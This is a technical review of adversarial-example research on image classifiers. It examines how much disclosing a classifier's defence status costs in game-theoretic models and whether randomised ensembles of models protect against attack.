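The two are equal when 29.72q = 6.40, which gives q = 0.2153. Putting this into either line gives 36.07, the value of the Nash game. By the same calculation, the attacker uses the undefended surrogate with probability 1.57/29.72, or 5.28%.

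If the defender has to reveal its choice, it can expect 58.16% error with an undefended model and 36.41% with a defended one, so it chooses the defended model. Disclosure raises its expected error from 36.07% to 36.41%, an increase of 0.34 percentage points, or about 17 more misclassified pictures in 5,000.

A defender can do better with an undefended model when the attacker has prepared for a defended one. An attack that uses a defended surrogate adds 10.62 points to the error of undefended models and 8.07 points to that of defended models, so the defence does reduce the attack's effect. But defended models misclassify 28.34% of the pictures without any attack, compared with 24.22% for undefended models. This difference of 4.12 points is larger than the 2.55 points of protection, so the undefended models' error under attack is 1.57 points lower.

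At the Nash equilibrium, the attacker uses the defended surrogate about 95% of the time because it can work out that the defender will usually defend. The attacker therefore learns little from an announcement that the model is defended. This is why disclosure can harm security so little even though choosing the right surrogate matters so much to the attack.

The payoffs for the same attack on CIFAR-10 are:

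| | Target undefended | Target defended |
|---|---|---|
| **Surrogate undefended** | 85.55 | 15.68 |
| **Surrogate defended** | 29.82 | 29.47 |

Here the attacker gains far more from matching the surrogate to the target. Against a defended target, a matching surrogate raises the error rate from 15.68% to 29.47%. Defended models have an error rate of 12.28% without any attack, so matching makes the attack add about five times as much error.

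Disclosure nevertheless does not increase the defender's error. The defended model has the lower error against either surrogate, though by only 0.35 points against a defended surrogate. The defender therefore always defends, the attacker can predict this, and the error is 29.47% with or without disclosure.

### The cost for all nine attacks

Fenaux and colleagues solved the same two games for every attack on both datasets. The table shows how much disclosure hurts the defender, in percentage points, and how often a defender that can keep its choice secret should run an undefended model.

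| Attack | CIFAR-10, cost | CIFAR-10, undefended target | ImageNet, cost | ImageNet, undefended target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 1.04 | 12.26% | 0.64 | 14.52% |
| OPS | 0.49 | 7.10% | 0.29 | 7.83% |
| PGN | 0.42 | 14.94% | 0.35 | 15.33% |
| Admix | 0.28 | 13.84% | 0.32 | 12.66% |
| CDTP | 0.05 | 0.83% | 0.02 | 0.56% |
| VNI-FGSM | 0 | 0% | 0.34 | 21.53% |
| BIA | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| LGV | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
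| SSAH | 0 | 0% | 0 | 100% |

Disclosure hurt the defender in 11 of the 18 cases, by an average of 0.46 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on ImageNet. The size of the harm is more informative than the number of cases, because revealing a fixed choice can never help the defender in a zero-sum game.

Disclosure hurts the defender most against AutoAttack, because its perturbations are unusually specialised. Perturbations made on a defended CIFAR-10 surrogate cause 25.05% error on defended models but only 16.55% on undefended ones. A defender that can keep its choice of model secret gets this 8.5-point advantage about 12% of the time, and disclosure removes it. With CDTP the advantage is 6.35 points, but the attacker gains so little from using a defended surrogate against a defended target that the defender should run an undefended model less than 1% of the time.

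The seven zeros have two causes. With BIA and SSAH, one surrogate is better for the attacker whatever the target is, so learning the defender's choice would not change its attack. With LGV on both datasets, and with VNI-FGSM on CIFAR-10, the attacker wants to match its surrogate to the target, but the defender always defends.

SSAH on ImageNet is the only case in which the defender should never defend. The attack is so weak that, even with the better surrogate, it raises the error of undefended models to only 25.86%, which is lower than the error of defended models under no attack.

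### When the attacker also picks its attack

A real attacker can choose among methods, so Fenaux and colleagues solve a second game, the Attack and Surrogate game, in which the attacker picks both an attack and a kind of surrogate. This gives the attacker 18 options, while the defender still has two.

On CIFAR-10, the attacker always uses VNI-FGSM with a defended surrogate and the defender always defends. The error is 29.47% in both the Nash and the Stackelberg game, so disclosure does not hurt the defender. Disclosure hurt the defender most when the attacker had to use AutoAttack, but AutoAttack causes only 25.05% error on defended models, so an attacker who is free to choose has no reason to pick it.

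On ImageNet, VNI-FGSM with a defended surrogate is again the best attack on a defended target. If the defender sometimes runs an undefended model, however, the attacker's best alternative is now OPS with an undefended surrogate. OPS causes 67.96% error on undefended models and 32.01% on defended ones, so it beats VNI-FGSM with an undefended surrogate against both. The attacker expects

- 32.01 + 35.95q from OPS with an undefended surrogate, and
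- 36.41 − 1.57q from VNI-FGSM with a defended one.

These are equal at q = 0.1173, and none of the other 16 options does better there. The defender runs an undefended model 11.73% of the time, down from 21.53% when VNI-FGSM was the only attack. The attacker uses OPS 4.18% of the time and VNI-FGSM 95.82% of the time.

The error is then 36.23%, and disclosure again raises it, this time to 36.41%. This increase of 0.18 percentage points is about half the increase with VNI-FGSM alone. A better range of attacks makes an undefended model riskier to run, so the defender has less secrecy to lose.

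### Attacks that earlier tests understated

The study's larger numbers concern how researchers test transferable attacks. In many benchmarks, researchers prepare attacks only on undefended surrogates, even when the targets are defended. Fenaux and colleagues measured the effect of this practice with a third game, in which the attacker can choose any of the nine attacks but must use an undefended surrogate. In this game, the defender always defends, and the attacker's best choice on both datasets is OPS.

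Defended CIFAR-10 models have a 16.89% error rate under OPS when the attacker uses an undefended surrogate. The rate rises by 12.58 points, to 29.47%, when the attacker may also use a defended surrogate. The damage from the attack, which excludes errors the models make without it, grows from 4.61 points to 17.19, a factor of 3.73. On ImageNet, the option of a defended surrogate raises the error rate by 4.22 points and the damage by a factor of 2.15.

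Wang and colleagues still followed the older practice in their February 2026 benchmark. By default, they prepared each attack on an undefended ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and then tested it on other undefended models and on five defences. They limited the perturbation to 16/255.

In their results, a basic attack that takes repeated gradient steps causes 36.5% error on VGG-16, an undefended model. Adding momentum and VNI-FGSM's correction for nearby gradients raises this to 70.8%. On an adversarially trained model, the same changes raise the error only from 39.7% to 41.9%. The surrogate may be limiting the improvement there, so the last two figures alone don't show that better attacks hardly matter to defended models.

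Djilani and colleagues had already used defended surrogates against some of the strongest RobustBench models, raising the success rate of one attack, BASES, from 1.26% to 12.55%. Fenaux and colleagues therefore say in their AAMAS paper that they "reinforce the finding" that matching the surrogate to the target helps, and they encourage anyone developing a new attack or defence to include defended surrogates in the tests.

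In both teams' results, the defences limit the damage from attacks. Even with its best attack and a defended surrogate, the attacker in the Attack and Surrogate game adds only about 8 percentage points to the error of defended ImageNet models.

### What the authors conclude

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency "can incur a security cost", even when the defender reveals only that its model is defended. They grant that people often consider secrecy insufficient as a defence on its own, but they call hiding the defence status "a beneficial strategy for the defender" against transferable attacks. They also treat the result as a sign of a wider conflict between transparency and security in AI.

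Their evidence supports the claim that disclosure can reduce robustness. It gives less support to their description of the damage as non-trivial, since robustness falls by 0 and 0.18 points when the attacker can choose its method. They reply that the attacker learns only one fact, with no details of the model or the defence. More detailed disclosures could well reduce robustness further, but the study doesn't measure their effect.

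They also conclude from the mixed equilibria that fixed, openly announced strategies are unlikely to give the best protection. They suggest that defenders combine several defences, preferably ones for which an attack on one does not carry over well to another. The mixtures they measured combine defended models with undefended ones, and the benefit of mixing in secret is by definition the same fraction of a point that defenders lose by disclosing. They expect a mixture of different defences to do much better, but leave testing this to later work.

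## How much does the measured cost depend on the assumptions?

When Fenaux and colleagues solved the game for one attack, VNI-FGSM, on ImageNet, disclosure raised the defender's error by 0.34 percentage points. They assumed that a defender who discloses anything discloses one fixed choice, that every input is an attack, and that the attacker has already worked out how a sensible defender would behave. Changing one of these assumptions can remove the increase or make it almost twenty times as large.

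The recalculations in this section start from the error rates in their published tables, but Fenaux and colleagues did not report these variants themselves. Most of them need only the figures for VNI-FGSM, split into the errors a model makes anyway and the errors the attack adds, in percentage points:

| | ImageNet, target undefended | ImageNet, target defended | CIFAR-10, target undefended | CIFAR-10, target defended |
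|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Error with no attack** | 24.22 | 28.34 | 5.98 | 12.28 |
| **Added from an undefended surrogate** | 33.94 | 1.67 | 79.57 | 3.40 |
| **Added from a defended surrogate** | 10.62 | 8.07 | 23.84 | 17.19 |

### A defender that may publish its odds

The published comparison changes two things at once, because a defender that discloses must also pick a single model, while one that doesn't disclose can run the undefended model 21.53% of the time. If the defender instead keeps randomising and publishes the 21.53% figure, the attacker expects 30.01 + 28.15 × 0.2153 = 36.07 with an undefended surrogate and 36.41 − 1.57 × 0.2153 = 36.07 with a defended one, the same as when the odds were secret.

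By the minimax theorem, the same holds for the other attacks on both datasets and for the games in which the attacker also picks its attack. All of the measured cost therefore comes from the rule that the defender can't commit to a mixture.

Fenaux and colleagues have a reason for the rule, since they define transparency as the attacker knowing the defender's decision. They have in mind companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which publicly describe the defences on their products. These companies announce that a particular product has a defence. If a company announced instead that a model was defended with probability 78%, customers would presumably ask which version they were getting. Fenaux and colleagues also count the loss of flexibility as part of the harm, because a defender that openly follows one fixed strategy gives up its alternatives.

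This seems a fair description of how companies disclose defences now. But it means the 0.34 points measure the harm from naming the model in use, not from telling attackers how the defender chooses.

### Errors the model would make anyway

When the attacker uses VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the only reason to run an undefended model is that it makes fewer mistakes unrelated to the attack.

If only the added errors count, the defended model does better than the undefended one against either surrogate, with 1.67 points of added error instead of 33.94 against one and 8.07 instead of 10.62 against the other. The defender therefore always defends, and because the attacker can predict this, the cost of disclosure falls from 0.34 to zero.

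Excluding ordinary errors also removes most of the other costs, leaving four of the 11 positive costs in the study. The largest is 0.27 points, for AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The others are about 0.04 points each for AutoAttack on ImageNet and OPS on CIFAR-10, and less than 0.001 points for CDTP on CIFAR-10. If the attacker can choose among all nine attacks, the cost is zero on both datasets.

There is a good case for counting a model's ordinary mistakes, because its operator has to deal with them. But most of these mistakes happen on inputs that nobody has tampered with, and the published game has no such inputs.

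### When attackers alter only some of the inputs

In *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021) objected that research on adversarial examples usually assumes that attackers alter either all inputs or none. They scored a model by its accuracy on clean and attacked inputs, each weighted by how common those inputs are. Using published results for a well-known adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, they found that the undefended version gives more correct answers when attackers alter fewer than about 17% of inputs. They thought the real share might be as low as 1%.

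Their own game asks whether attacking and defending are worthwhile, given what each costs, and it has no disclosure in it. But the share of attacked inputs is easy to add to the Surrogate game. Let p be that share. The defender's total error is then its ordinary error plus p times the error that the attack adds. On ImageNet this gives:

| | Target undefended | Target defended |
|---|---|---|
| **Surrogate undefended** | 24.22 + 33.94p | 28.34 + 1.67p |
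| **Surrogate defended** | 24.22 + 10.62p | 28.34 + 8.07p |

When p is below 12.8%, the undefended model has the lower total error against either surrogate, so the defender never defends, and revealing this does not increase its error.

Above 12.8%, the defender wants to mix. The odds that leave the attacker indifferent are still 21.53%, because p multiplies every term in which the two surrogates differ and so cancels out. A defender that must reveal its choice does best with the undefended model until p reaches 15.9%, and with the defended model after that. From there on, disclosure costs

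0.2153 × (4.12 − 2.55p).

The defended model's ordinary error rate is 4.12 points higher on all inputs, but its 2.55 points of protection count only on inputs that attackers alter. As attacks become rarer, the defender therefore gains more from occasionally using an undefended model, and from the secrecy that makes this safe. The cost peaks at 0.80 points when the share of inputs attacked, p, is 15.9%, and falls to the published 0.34 when every input is an attack.

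The cost changes more on CIFAR-10. The published cost for VNI-FGSM there is zero only because attackers are assumed to alter every image. By the same method, the cost is positive if they alter any share p between about 8% and 95%, and it peaks at 1.12 points when p is about 10%.

| Share of inputs attacked | Cost on ImageNet, in points | Cost on CIFAR-10, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 1.06 |
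| 16% | 0.80 | 1.04 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 100% | 0.34 | 0 |

If the attacker can pick any of the nine attacks, the peaks fall to 0.45 points on ImageNet, at a share of about 11%, and 0.85 points on CIFAR-10, at a share of about 8%.

These costs are averages over all inputs, and an attacker presumably cares only about the ones it has altered. That doesn't change which surrogate it should use, but its gain can be far larger than the defender's loss. On ImageNet with 15% of inputs attacked, a defender that has to reveal its choice runs the undefended model, and its error on the attacked inputs rises from 36.07% to 58.16%. Its total error rises by only 0.57 points, because it makes fewer mistakes on the unaltered inputs.

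An operator may not be willing to make that trade. Samsinger and colleagues assumed that a mistake on an attacked input is as bad for the defender as any other mistake, but a bank probably loses more from passing a fraudulent payment than from delaying an honest one. If a share p of inputs is attacked and a mistake on one of them is w times as bad, the defender should act as if the share were wp/(1 − p + wp). With attacks on 1% of inputs and w = 20, that is about 17%, close to where disclosure hurts the defender most on ImageNet. With w = 10 it is about 9%, and the defender should run the undefended model and has no reason to hide it.

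A small p with a large w describes most deployed classifiers better than p = 100%. The answer is then sensitive to both p and w, which few operators know well.

### What the attacker would have done without the announcement

In the published ImageNet game, telling the attacker that the target is defended changes its behaviour only in the 5.28% of cases where it would otherwise have used an undefended surrogate. In those cases, the attacker gains 36.41 − 30.01 = 6.40 points by switching, so its average gain across all cases is 0.0528 × 6.40 ≈ 0.34 points, which matches the published figure.

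If the attacker would otherwise use an undefended surrogate with probability x, the cost of telling it that the target is defended is 6.40x points. For an attacker that would always use an undefended surrogate (x = 1), the cost is 6.40 points. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding cost is 29.47 − 15.68 = 13.79 points, although the published cost for that attack is zero.

The Nash baseline hides these losses because it assumes an attacker that has already deduced how often this defender defends.

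Letting the attacker pick its attack doesn't help much. If it starts with only undefended surrogates, its best choice against a defended target is OPS, and disclosure then hurts the defender by 4.40 points on ImageNet and 12.58 on CIFAR-10. In the measurements by Awad and colleagues, a well-prepared attacker gains nothing from disclosure, but disclosure to an attacker that starts with undefended surrogates would raise a defended model's error from 51.9% to 86.8%.

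A rational attacker can start with the wrong surrogate. On ImageNet, an undefended surrogate is the better choice if the attacker believes the chance that the target is undefended is above 21.53%. An attacker who knows that a third of comparable models have no defence, but cannot tell which ones, should therefore use an undefended surrogate against all of them. A defended model then loses 6.40 points if its defence is revealed. If nearly all models are defended and attackers know it, the model loses no points from the same disclosure.

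Some evidence suggests that real attackers are closer to x = 1. Researchers have mostly built their test attacks on undefended surrogates, so an attacker who copies the default settings of a published benchmark will do the same. The people who got past the commercial phishing detector mostly cropped and blurred their images and seem not to have used a surrogate.

The last example also shows a weakness in the figure of 6.40, which depends on an attacker who hasn't thought about defences before the announcement but reacts perfectly to it afterwards. A company's statement will not prompt someone who only blurs images to find a defended surrogate. A somewhat more capable attacker, however, can download one, since RobustBench distributes defended models freely.

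The advantage of secrecy may also not last. *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, a study of attacks that combine surrogates with queries, points out that an attacker who can see which attempts work can try different sets of surrogates and keep the best. Secrecy should help most against attackers who get one try or never learn whether they succeeded.

For a company deciding whether to publish, the size of x probably matters more than anything else in the model. The measurements provide a lot of information about what an attacker gains by switching surrogates, but none about how many attackers would have switched anyway.

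### Attackers with more options

An attacker could prepare a single perturbation that works on several surrogates of both kinds, instead of choosing one kind. If that perturbation did as well against each target as the best specialised one, the attacker would not need to know which target it faced, and disclosure would not reduce the model's security.

Even a less effective perturbation could eliminate the measured cost. If VNI-FGSM from a defended ImageNet surrogate gained another 1.57 points against undefended targets and lost nothing against defended ones, the defender would always defend, and the cost would be zero.

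Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, came close to covering both kinds of target. They used four undefended and two adversarially trained surrogates together. Their strongest attack fooled most of 16 undefended models more than 99% of the time and each of eight adversarially trained models more than half the time. But the perturbation limit was 16/255, four times what Fenaux and colleagues allowed on ImageNet, and some targets shared a design with one of the surrogates.

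Other results are less favourable to the attacker. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019), perturbations from a set of five surrogates succeeded 63.5% of the time against an ordinary CIFAR-10 model but only 9.5% against a robust one. For later experiments, the researchers went back to separate sets of surrogates for the two kinds of target. *TransferBench* tested attacks with several surrogates in 17 settings and found that existing methods do not carry over well to the harder ones. It is therefore still plausible that the attacker has to choose between the two kinds of target at small perturbation limits, but a better combined attack could eliminate the cost.

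An attacker can also adapt its method to a particular defence, but none of the nine attacks in the study does this. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that got around thirteen published defences for image classifiers, even though their inventors had tried to test them against adapted attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, so the attack had to be tuned to each defence. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) cites and extends 2025 work on language models, which found that defences that held up well against fixed attacks often failed once attackers adapted to them.

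Tuning an attack to a defence has the opposite effect from combining surrogates. The attacker has to know, or find out, which defence it is facing, which is more than the single fact disclosed in the Surrogate game. The published figures therefore can't be applied to an announcement that names the defence.

### Averages and sampling error

Each payoff is an average over many target models, but an operator has only one model. On ImageNet, the measured cost for the VNI-FGSM attack depends on the defended models' average ordinary error rate of 28.34%. If an operator's defended model has an ordinary error rate of 26.77% or less and is otherwise average, the operator has no reason to run an undefended model and loses nothing by disclosure.

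Defended models also differ in what they defend against. Djilani and colleagues tested one that combines an adversarially trained network with an undefended one. It came second among their nine defended models against AutoAttack with full access to the model. But against several attacks from undefended surrogates, it did worse than models with much older and simpler defences, probably because of its undefended half. An attacker who heard only that this model was defended might well switch to a less effective surrogate.

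The choice of surrogate matters too. The published games use the median defended surrogate, and the least and most robust ones give different costs:

| Attack and dataset | Least robust surrogate | Median surrogate | Most robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **VNI-FGSM, ImageNet** | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| **VNI-FGSM, CIFAR-10** | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| **AutoAttack, CIFAR-10** | 0.18 | 1.04 | 0.49 |

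The largest cost in the study, 1.04 points, is nearly six times the cost with another defended surrogate. An attacker free to choose would use the median surrogate in that case, because it does the most damage to defended targets. That makes 1.04 a reasonable figure to report, although it depends heavily on one model.

Fenaux and colleagues report no confidence intervals or repeated runs, so it is hard to say which costs are distinguishable from zero. The smallest, 0.02 points for CDTP on ImageNet, equals one image in 5,000.

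On 5,000 pictures, the standard error of one model's error rate is about 0.7 percentage points when the rate is near 36%. Comparing two models on the same pictures is only somewhat more precise. If one model is right and the other wrong on 20% of the pictures, the standard error of the difference is about 0.6 points. The ImageNet cost for VNI-FGSM depends on the 1.57-point difference between 36.41% and 34.84%, so the choice of pictures alone probably doesn't explain it.

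The choice of models is a bigger problem. The ImageNet averages cover 17 defended and 68 undefended targets. If error rates within each group have a standard deviation of 5 points, which is a reasonable guess, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 1.4 points, nearly as large as the difference itself. A different set of defended models could easily have given a cost of zero, or twice the published figure.

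Randomness in the attacks seems to matter less. Djilani and colleagues, who used the same number of ImageNet pictures and the same limit, repeated their runs and found standard deviations of 0.2 points or less for nearly every attack on a defended model.

Noise in the measurements also biases the cost of naming one model upward. This cost can't be negative, so errors can create a false cost but can't create a negative one that would cancel it out. Fenaux and colleagues increase the bias by averaging only the nonzero costs, which gives 0.46 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on ImageNet. Including the zeros lowers these averages to 0.25 and 0.22.

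The measured cost for AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 is the least likely to be due to sampling. With the median surrogate, the error rate of defended models is 8.5 points higher than that of undefended ones, a gap several times larger than the choice of pictures or targets could plausibly produce.

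## Can a defender publish its odds and still be protected by chance?

In the Surrogate game, a defender that mixed defended and undefended models could publish its odds without becoming less secure. But the attacker there could only use perturbations made on one kind of surrogate or the other. An attacker with copies of the defender's actual models can design a perturbation for the whole mixture, and randomizing then protects the defender only if no single perturbation works on all of the models.

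A defender that relies on chance runs a randomised classifier. It keeps several models and draws one, with set odds, for each input. The attacker may know every model and all the odds, but it has to submit its input before the draw.

### Two models, one perturbation

Suppose the attacker can alter a picture to fool model A or to fool model B, but no permitted change fools both. If the defender picks either model with equal probability, each change succeeds half the time, whereas an attacker that knew which model was running would always succeed. At any other odds, the attacker would target the likelier model and succeed more than half the time. If one change could fool both models, picking between them at random would give no protection.

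A test set usually contains pictures of both kinds. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) shows that with two models, every picture falls into one of five groups. The shares in the table below are invented. The last three columns give each group's contribution to the error under attack, in percentage points.

| What the attacker can do to the picture | Share of pictures | Always run A | Always run B | Even mix |
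|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fool A or B, but not with the same change** | 30% | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| **Fool both with one change** | 20% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **Fool only A** | 10% | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| **Fool only B** | 5% | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| **Fool neither** | 35% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total error** | | 60 | 55 | 42.5 |

The even mix has a lower error here than either model alone, and all of its advantage comes from the first row. If those 30% of pictures were in the second row instead, the even mix would have an error of 57.5%, and the defender would do better to always run B.

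Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that mixing two models helps exactly when the share of pictures in the first row is larger than the difference between the two models' errors under attack, as in the example, where 30 is larger than 5. They also prove that in that case the even mix is the only best one. Uneven odds, such as the 21.53% mix in the Surrogate game, are never the only best choice against an attacker that can tailor its perturbation to each picture and to the mixture.

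This method can't achieve much with only two models. Even when mixing helps, the error is at least half that of the worse model. Mixing a defended model with an undefended one is especially unlikely to help, because an attacker with the parameters can usually fool an undefended model on every picture. If the defended model's error is 55%, the gap between the two models' errors is 45 points, so for mixing to help, at least 45 of those 55 points would have to come from pictures in the first row.

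### The order of minimum and maximum

A model's adversarial risk is its expected error when the attacker makes the most harmful permitted change to every input. For a model θ it is

R(θ) = E[max over x′ of ℓ(θ, x′, y)],

where x′ ranges over all inputs within the limit ε of the original x, y is the correct label, and ℓ is 1 if the model gets x′ wrong and 0 otherwise. The expectation E is over the data. If the defender draws θ with odds μ, the risk becomes

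R(μ) = E[max over x′ of (average over θ of ℓ(θ, x′, y))].

The maximum comes before the average over models because the attacker chooses x′ without knowing the draw. If the draw leaks, the attacker can choose a different x′ for each model, so the order reverses. In the table, this raises the error of the even mix from 42.5% to 57.5%.

A defender that publishes its odds can reduce its risk to the minimum of R(μ) over μ. Publishing doesn't increase the defender's risk if the order of this minimum and the attacker's maximum doesn't affect the result, as in finite zero-sum games.

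*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with points on a line. Half of the data sits at 0 and has the label −1. A quarter sits at −1 and a quarter at 1, all with the label +1. The attacker may move any point by at most 1. One model labels everything left of −½ as +1, and the other labels everything right of ½ as +1.

Each model gets a quarter of the points wrong without an attack and all of them wrong under attack. If the defender picks between the two models with equal probability, the attacker can move the points at 0 to the left, which fools the first model, or to the right, which fools the second, so it succeeds on these points half the time. It can also move the other half of the points to 0, where both models get them wrong. The expected error under attack is therefore ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾.

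If the attacker always moved the points at 0 to the right and the defender knew it, the defender could run only the first model and reduce the error to ½. The attacker can prevent this by tossing a fair coin to choose each point's direction, which keeps the error at ¾ or more whatever the defender does. The attacker's coin toss and the defender's even mix of the two models form a Nash equilibrium. The error stays at ¾ if the defender publishes its odds, but rises to 1 if it reveals which model it will run.

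### When an equilibrium exists

A real attacker has a continuum of possible perturbations, so the minimax theorem for finite games doesn't settle whether publishing the odds is harmless in general. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) first examined whether a fixed model and a fixed attack could ever be in equilibrium.

They prove that this is impossible if the attacker incurs even a small penalty, either for each input it changes or for the distance it moves them. They assume that there are two classes, that inputs of either class can occur anywhere, and that each model classifies inputs by the sign of a continuous function. Because of the penalty, the attacker only moves inputs that it can get across the model's decision boundary. This leaves a strip next to the boundary with no inputs from one class, so the defender's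 best reply is to relabel the strip as the other class. The old attack is then no longer the best one.

The theorem doesn't hold without the penalty. Without it, the attacker may push every input towards the boundary, including those that can't cross it. Pinot and colleagues give an example with two bell-shaped distributions where this doesn't move the best boundary, so a pure equilibrium exists.

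They also prove that for any single model in their game, some mixture of models has a lower risk, even if the attacker knows the mixture and responds optimally. The theorem doesn't say how much lower. Their measure of risk also subtracts the attacker's penalty, which counts the attacker's loss as the defender's gain. In the mixtures they use, the second model runs so rarely that an attack fooling only that model would gain the attacker less than the penalty. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that mixing helps against an attacker that can change inputs without a penalty.

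Meunier and colleagues drop the penalty and let both sides randomise. They prove that swapping the order of the minimum and maximum does not change the game's value if the loss is bounded and meets a mild continuity condition. The usual count of classification errors meets that condition for neural networks with continuous activation functions.

The attacker always has an optimal strategy in this game. The defender may not have one, though it can get as close to the optimum as it likes, so in general the theorem guarantees only approximate equilibria. An exact equilibrium exists if the defender has a finite list of models, as any real defender does. One also exists for an infinite set of models if the set of parameters is compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and the loss meets a second continuity condition.

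The defender can therefore publish its best odds without losing any security. If only an approximate equilibrium exists, it can keep the loss arbitrarily small. An attacker that knows the odds gains nothing by randomising, since one fixed change to each input is always among its best replies.

Even the best mixture is not necessarily safe, and it is hard to find because computing the attacker's best reply is usually intractable. Meunier and colleagues therefore used an approximate method to train mixtures of up to four networks on CIFAR-10. The mixtures beat a single adversarially trained network by little more than 1%, and training two networks this way took about four times as long as ordinary adversarial training.

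### Early experiments with mixtures

Vorobeychik and Li (2014) had studied randomised classifiers before these theorems, in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*. In their model, the defender picks one of two classifiers at random, and the attacker infers how both behave from past decisions. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses one input that fools one of the classifiers. If the defender picks the other, the attack still succeeds with probability 1 − Δ, where Δ is how often the two classifiers disagree on ordinary inputs.

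The defender should then use even odds, regardless of how accurate each classifier is, and the attack succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2. But two good classifiers seldom disagree. If each is wrong on 2% of ordinary inputs, they disagree on at most 4% of them (Δ ≤ 0.04), and the attack still succeeds at least 98% of the time. Vorobeychik and Li found that against indiscriminate attacks, which affect a broad range of inputs, the defender should usually run only the more accurate classifier.

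In *MTDeep*, Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017) applied moving-target defence, an idea from computer security, to image classifiers. A system with this defence keeps switching between configurations so that attackers can't prepare for the one they will meet. They assumed that an attacker could learn the odds of each network being used by probing the system or watching its traffic, so they solved a Stackelberg game in which the defender commits to those odds. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the defender had three networks and the attacker had one attack designed for each. The table gives the percentage of images that each network misclassified.

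| | Attack on convolutional network | Attack on perceptron | Attack on recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Convolutional network** | 88.37 | 52.46 | 25.35 |
| **Multilayer perceptron** | 63.63 | 98.04 | 61.90 |
| **Recurrent network** | 64.28 | 75.92 | 90.35 |

The best single choice is the convolutional network, with an error of 88.4%. The best mixture runs the three networks 27.4%, 6.1% and 66.5% of the time, which makes all three attacks equally effective and lowers the error to about 71%. Choosing among them with equal odds gives 76%. Naming the network would raise the error by more than 17 points, whereas Fenaux and colleagues never measured harm from disclosure much above one point. The networks here had no defences, and the attacker had their parameters.

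On ImageNet, Sengupta and colleagues tested a mixture of six networks against universal perturbations, each of which fools one network on most pictures. The mixture classified 42% of the attacked pictures correctly, compared with 22% for the best single network.

They also tried adversarially trained networks on MNIST, and reported an error of about 24% for the mixture and 20% for the best single network. An optimal mixture can't have the higher error, because the defender could always run the single network. Solving their payoff table gives about 16% for the optimal mixture, and equal odds give about 23%, so they may have reported the wrong mixture. The 20% comes from an attack tested on only 20 images, where one image changes the error by five points, more than the four-point difference they reported.

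In *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) had the defender choose at random among whole defences instead of ordinary networks. The attacker knew everything about each defence but not which one the defender would draw. They tested seven defences, including adversarial training and random image transformations, against 28 attacks on CIFAR-10, and four defences against ten attacks on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The table shows accuracy under the most damaging attack.

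| | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| **Best single defence** | 45% | 11% |
| **One defence drawn with equal odds** | 51.64% | 18.25% |
| **One defence drawn with the best odds** | 56.37% | 22.36% |
| **Several defences voting** | about 63% | 24.5% |
| **Voting, with the option to reject an input** | 82.31% | 57.4% |

The third row shows that chance adds about 11 points on each dataset. The much larger figures in the last row come mostly from letting the system reject inputs as adversarial. On CIFAR-10, this option also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from about 96% to 83%.

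Each attack in this study targeted one or two defences. Rathbun and colleagues explain that their attack on several models at once took a lot of computation and did not work well on more than two. The mixture therefore achieved its 56.37% against those 28 attacks, and an attack on all seven defences might lower that figure.

### Attacks on the whole mixture

*Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) had already raised this objection to schemes that draw from a set of three to six known models. With so few models, an attacker might find one input that fools all of them. The paper proposed generating new models locally instead, so that attackers would not have copies.

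*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) strengthened the objection by re-examining the method that Pinot and colleagues had proposed for building mixtures. Pinot and colleagues had reported 55% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for a mixture of two networks, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. Their test attack tried to increase the average loss of the two networks. Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that such an attack can choose a change that fools neither network, even when another permitted change would fool one of them, which makes the mixture look safer than it is.

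When rebuilt with a small network, the mixture scored 61.1% under the older test and 40.7% under an attack designed for mixtures, while the single adversarially trained network scored 45.7%. The mixture did worse than the single network on all five network designs tested on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet too.

They also tested whether it helps to combine models whose weaknesses seem to differ, using three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each network classified about 87% of pictures correctly when the perturbations were made for one of the others. If no perturbation could fool more than one network, picking one of the three at random, with equal odds, would give the right answer at least two-thirds of the time. The measured accuracy was 14.88% at the usual perturbation limit. Perturbations made for one network rarely worked on another, but the attacker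 could still find perturbations that worked on several when it searched for them.

This result weakens Rathbun and colleagues' case for mixing defences, which relies partly on attacks against one defence transferring poorly to the others. It also weakens Fenaux and colleagues' suggestion that defenders combine defences with low transfer between them. That suggestion may still hold against an attacker who has only surrogate models and so can't search for perturbations that fool the real models together.

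The objection doesn't affect the theorems, because they concern the best mixture and the best reply to it, not any particular training method. Dbouk and Shanbhag explain in later work why this method failed. The method trains the second network only on adversarial examples made for the first, so an attacker can fool the second network on every picture. The gap between the two networks' errors is then too large for mixing to help.

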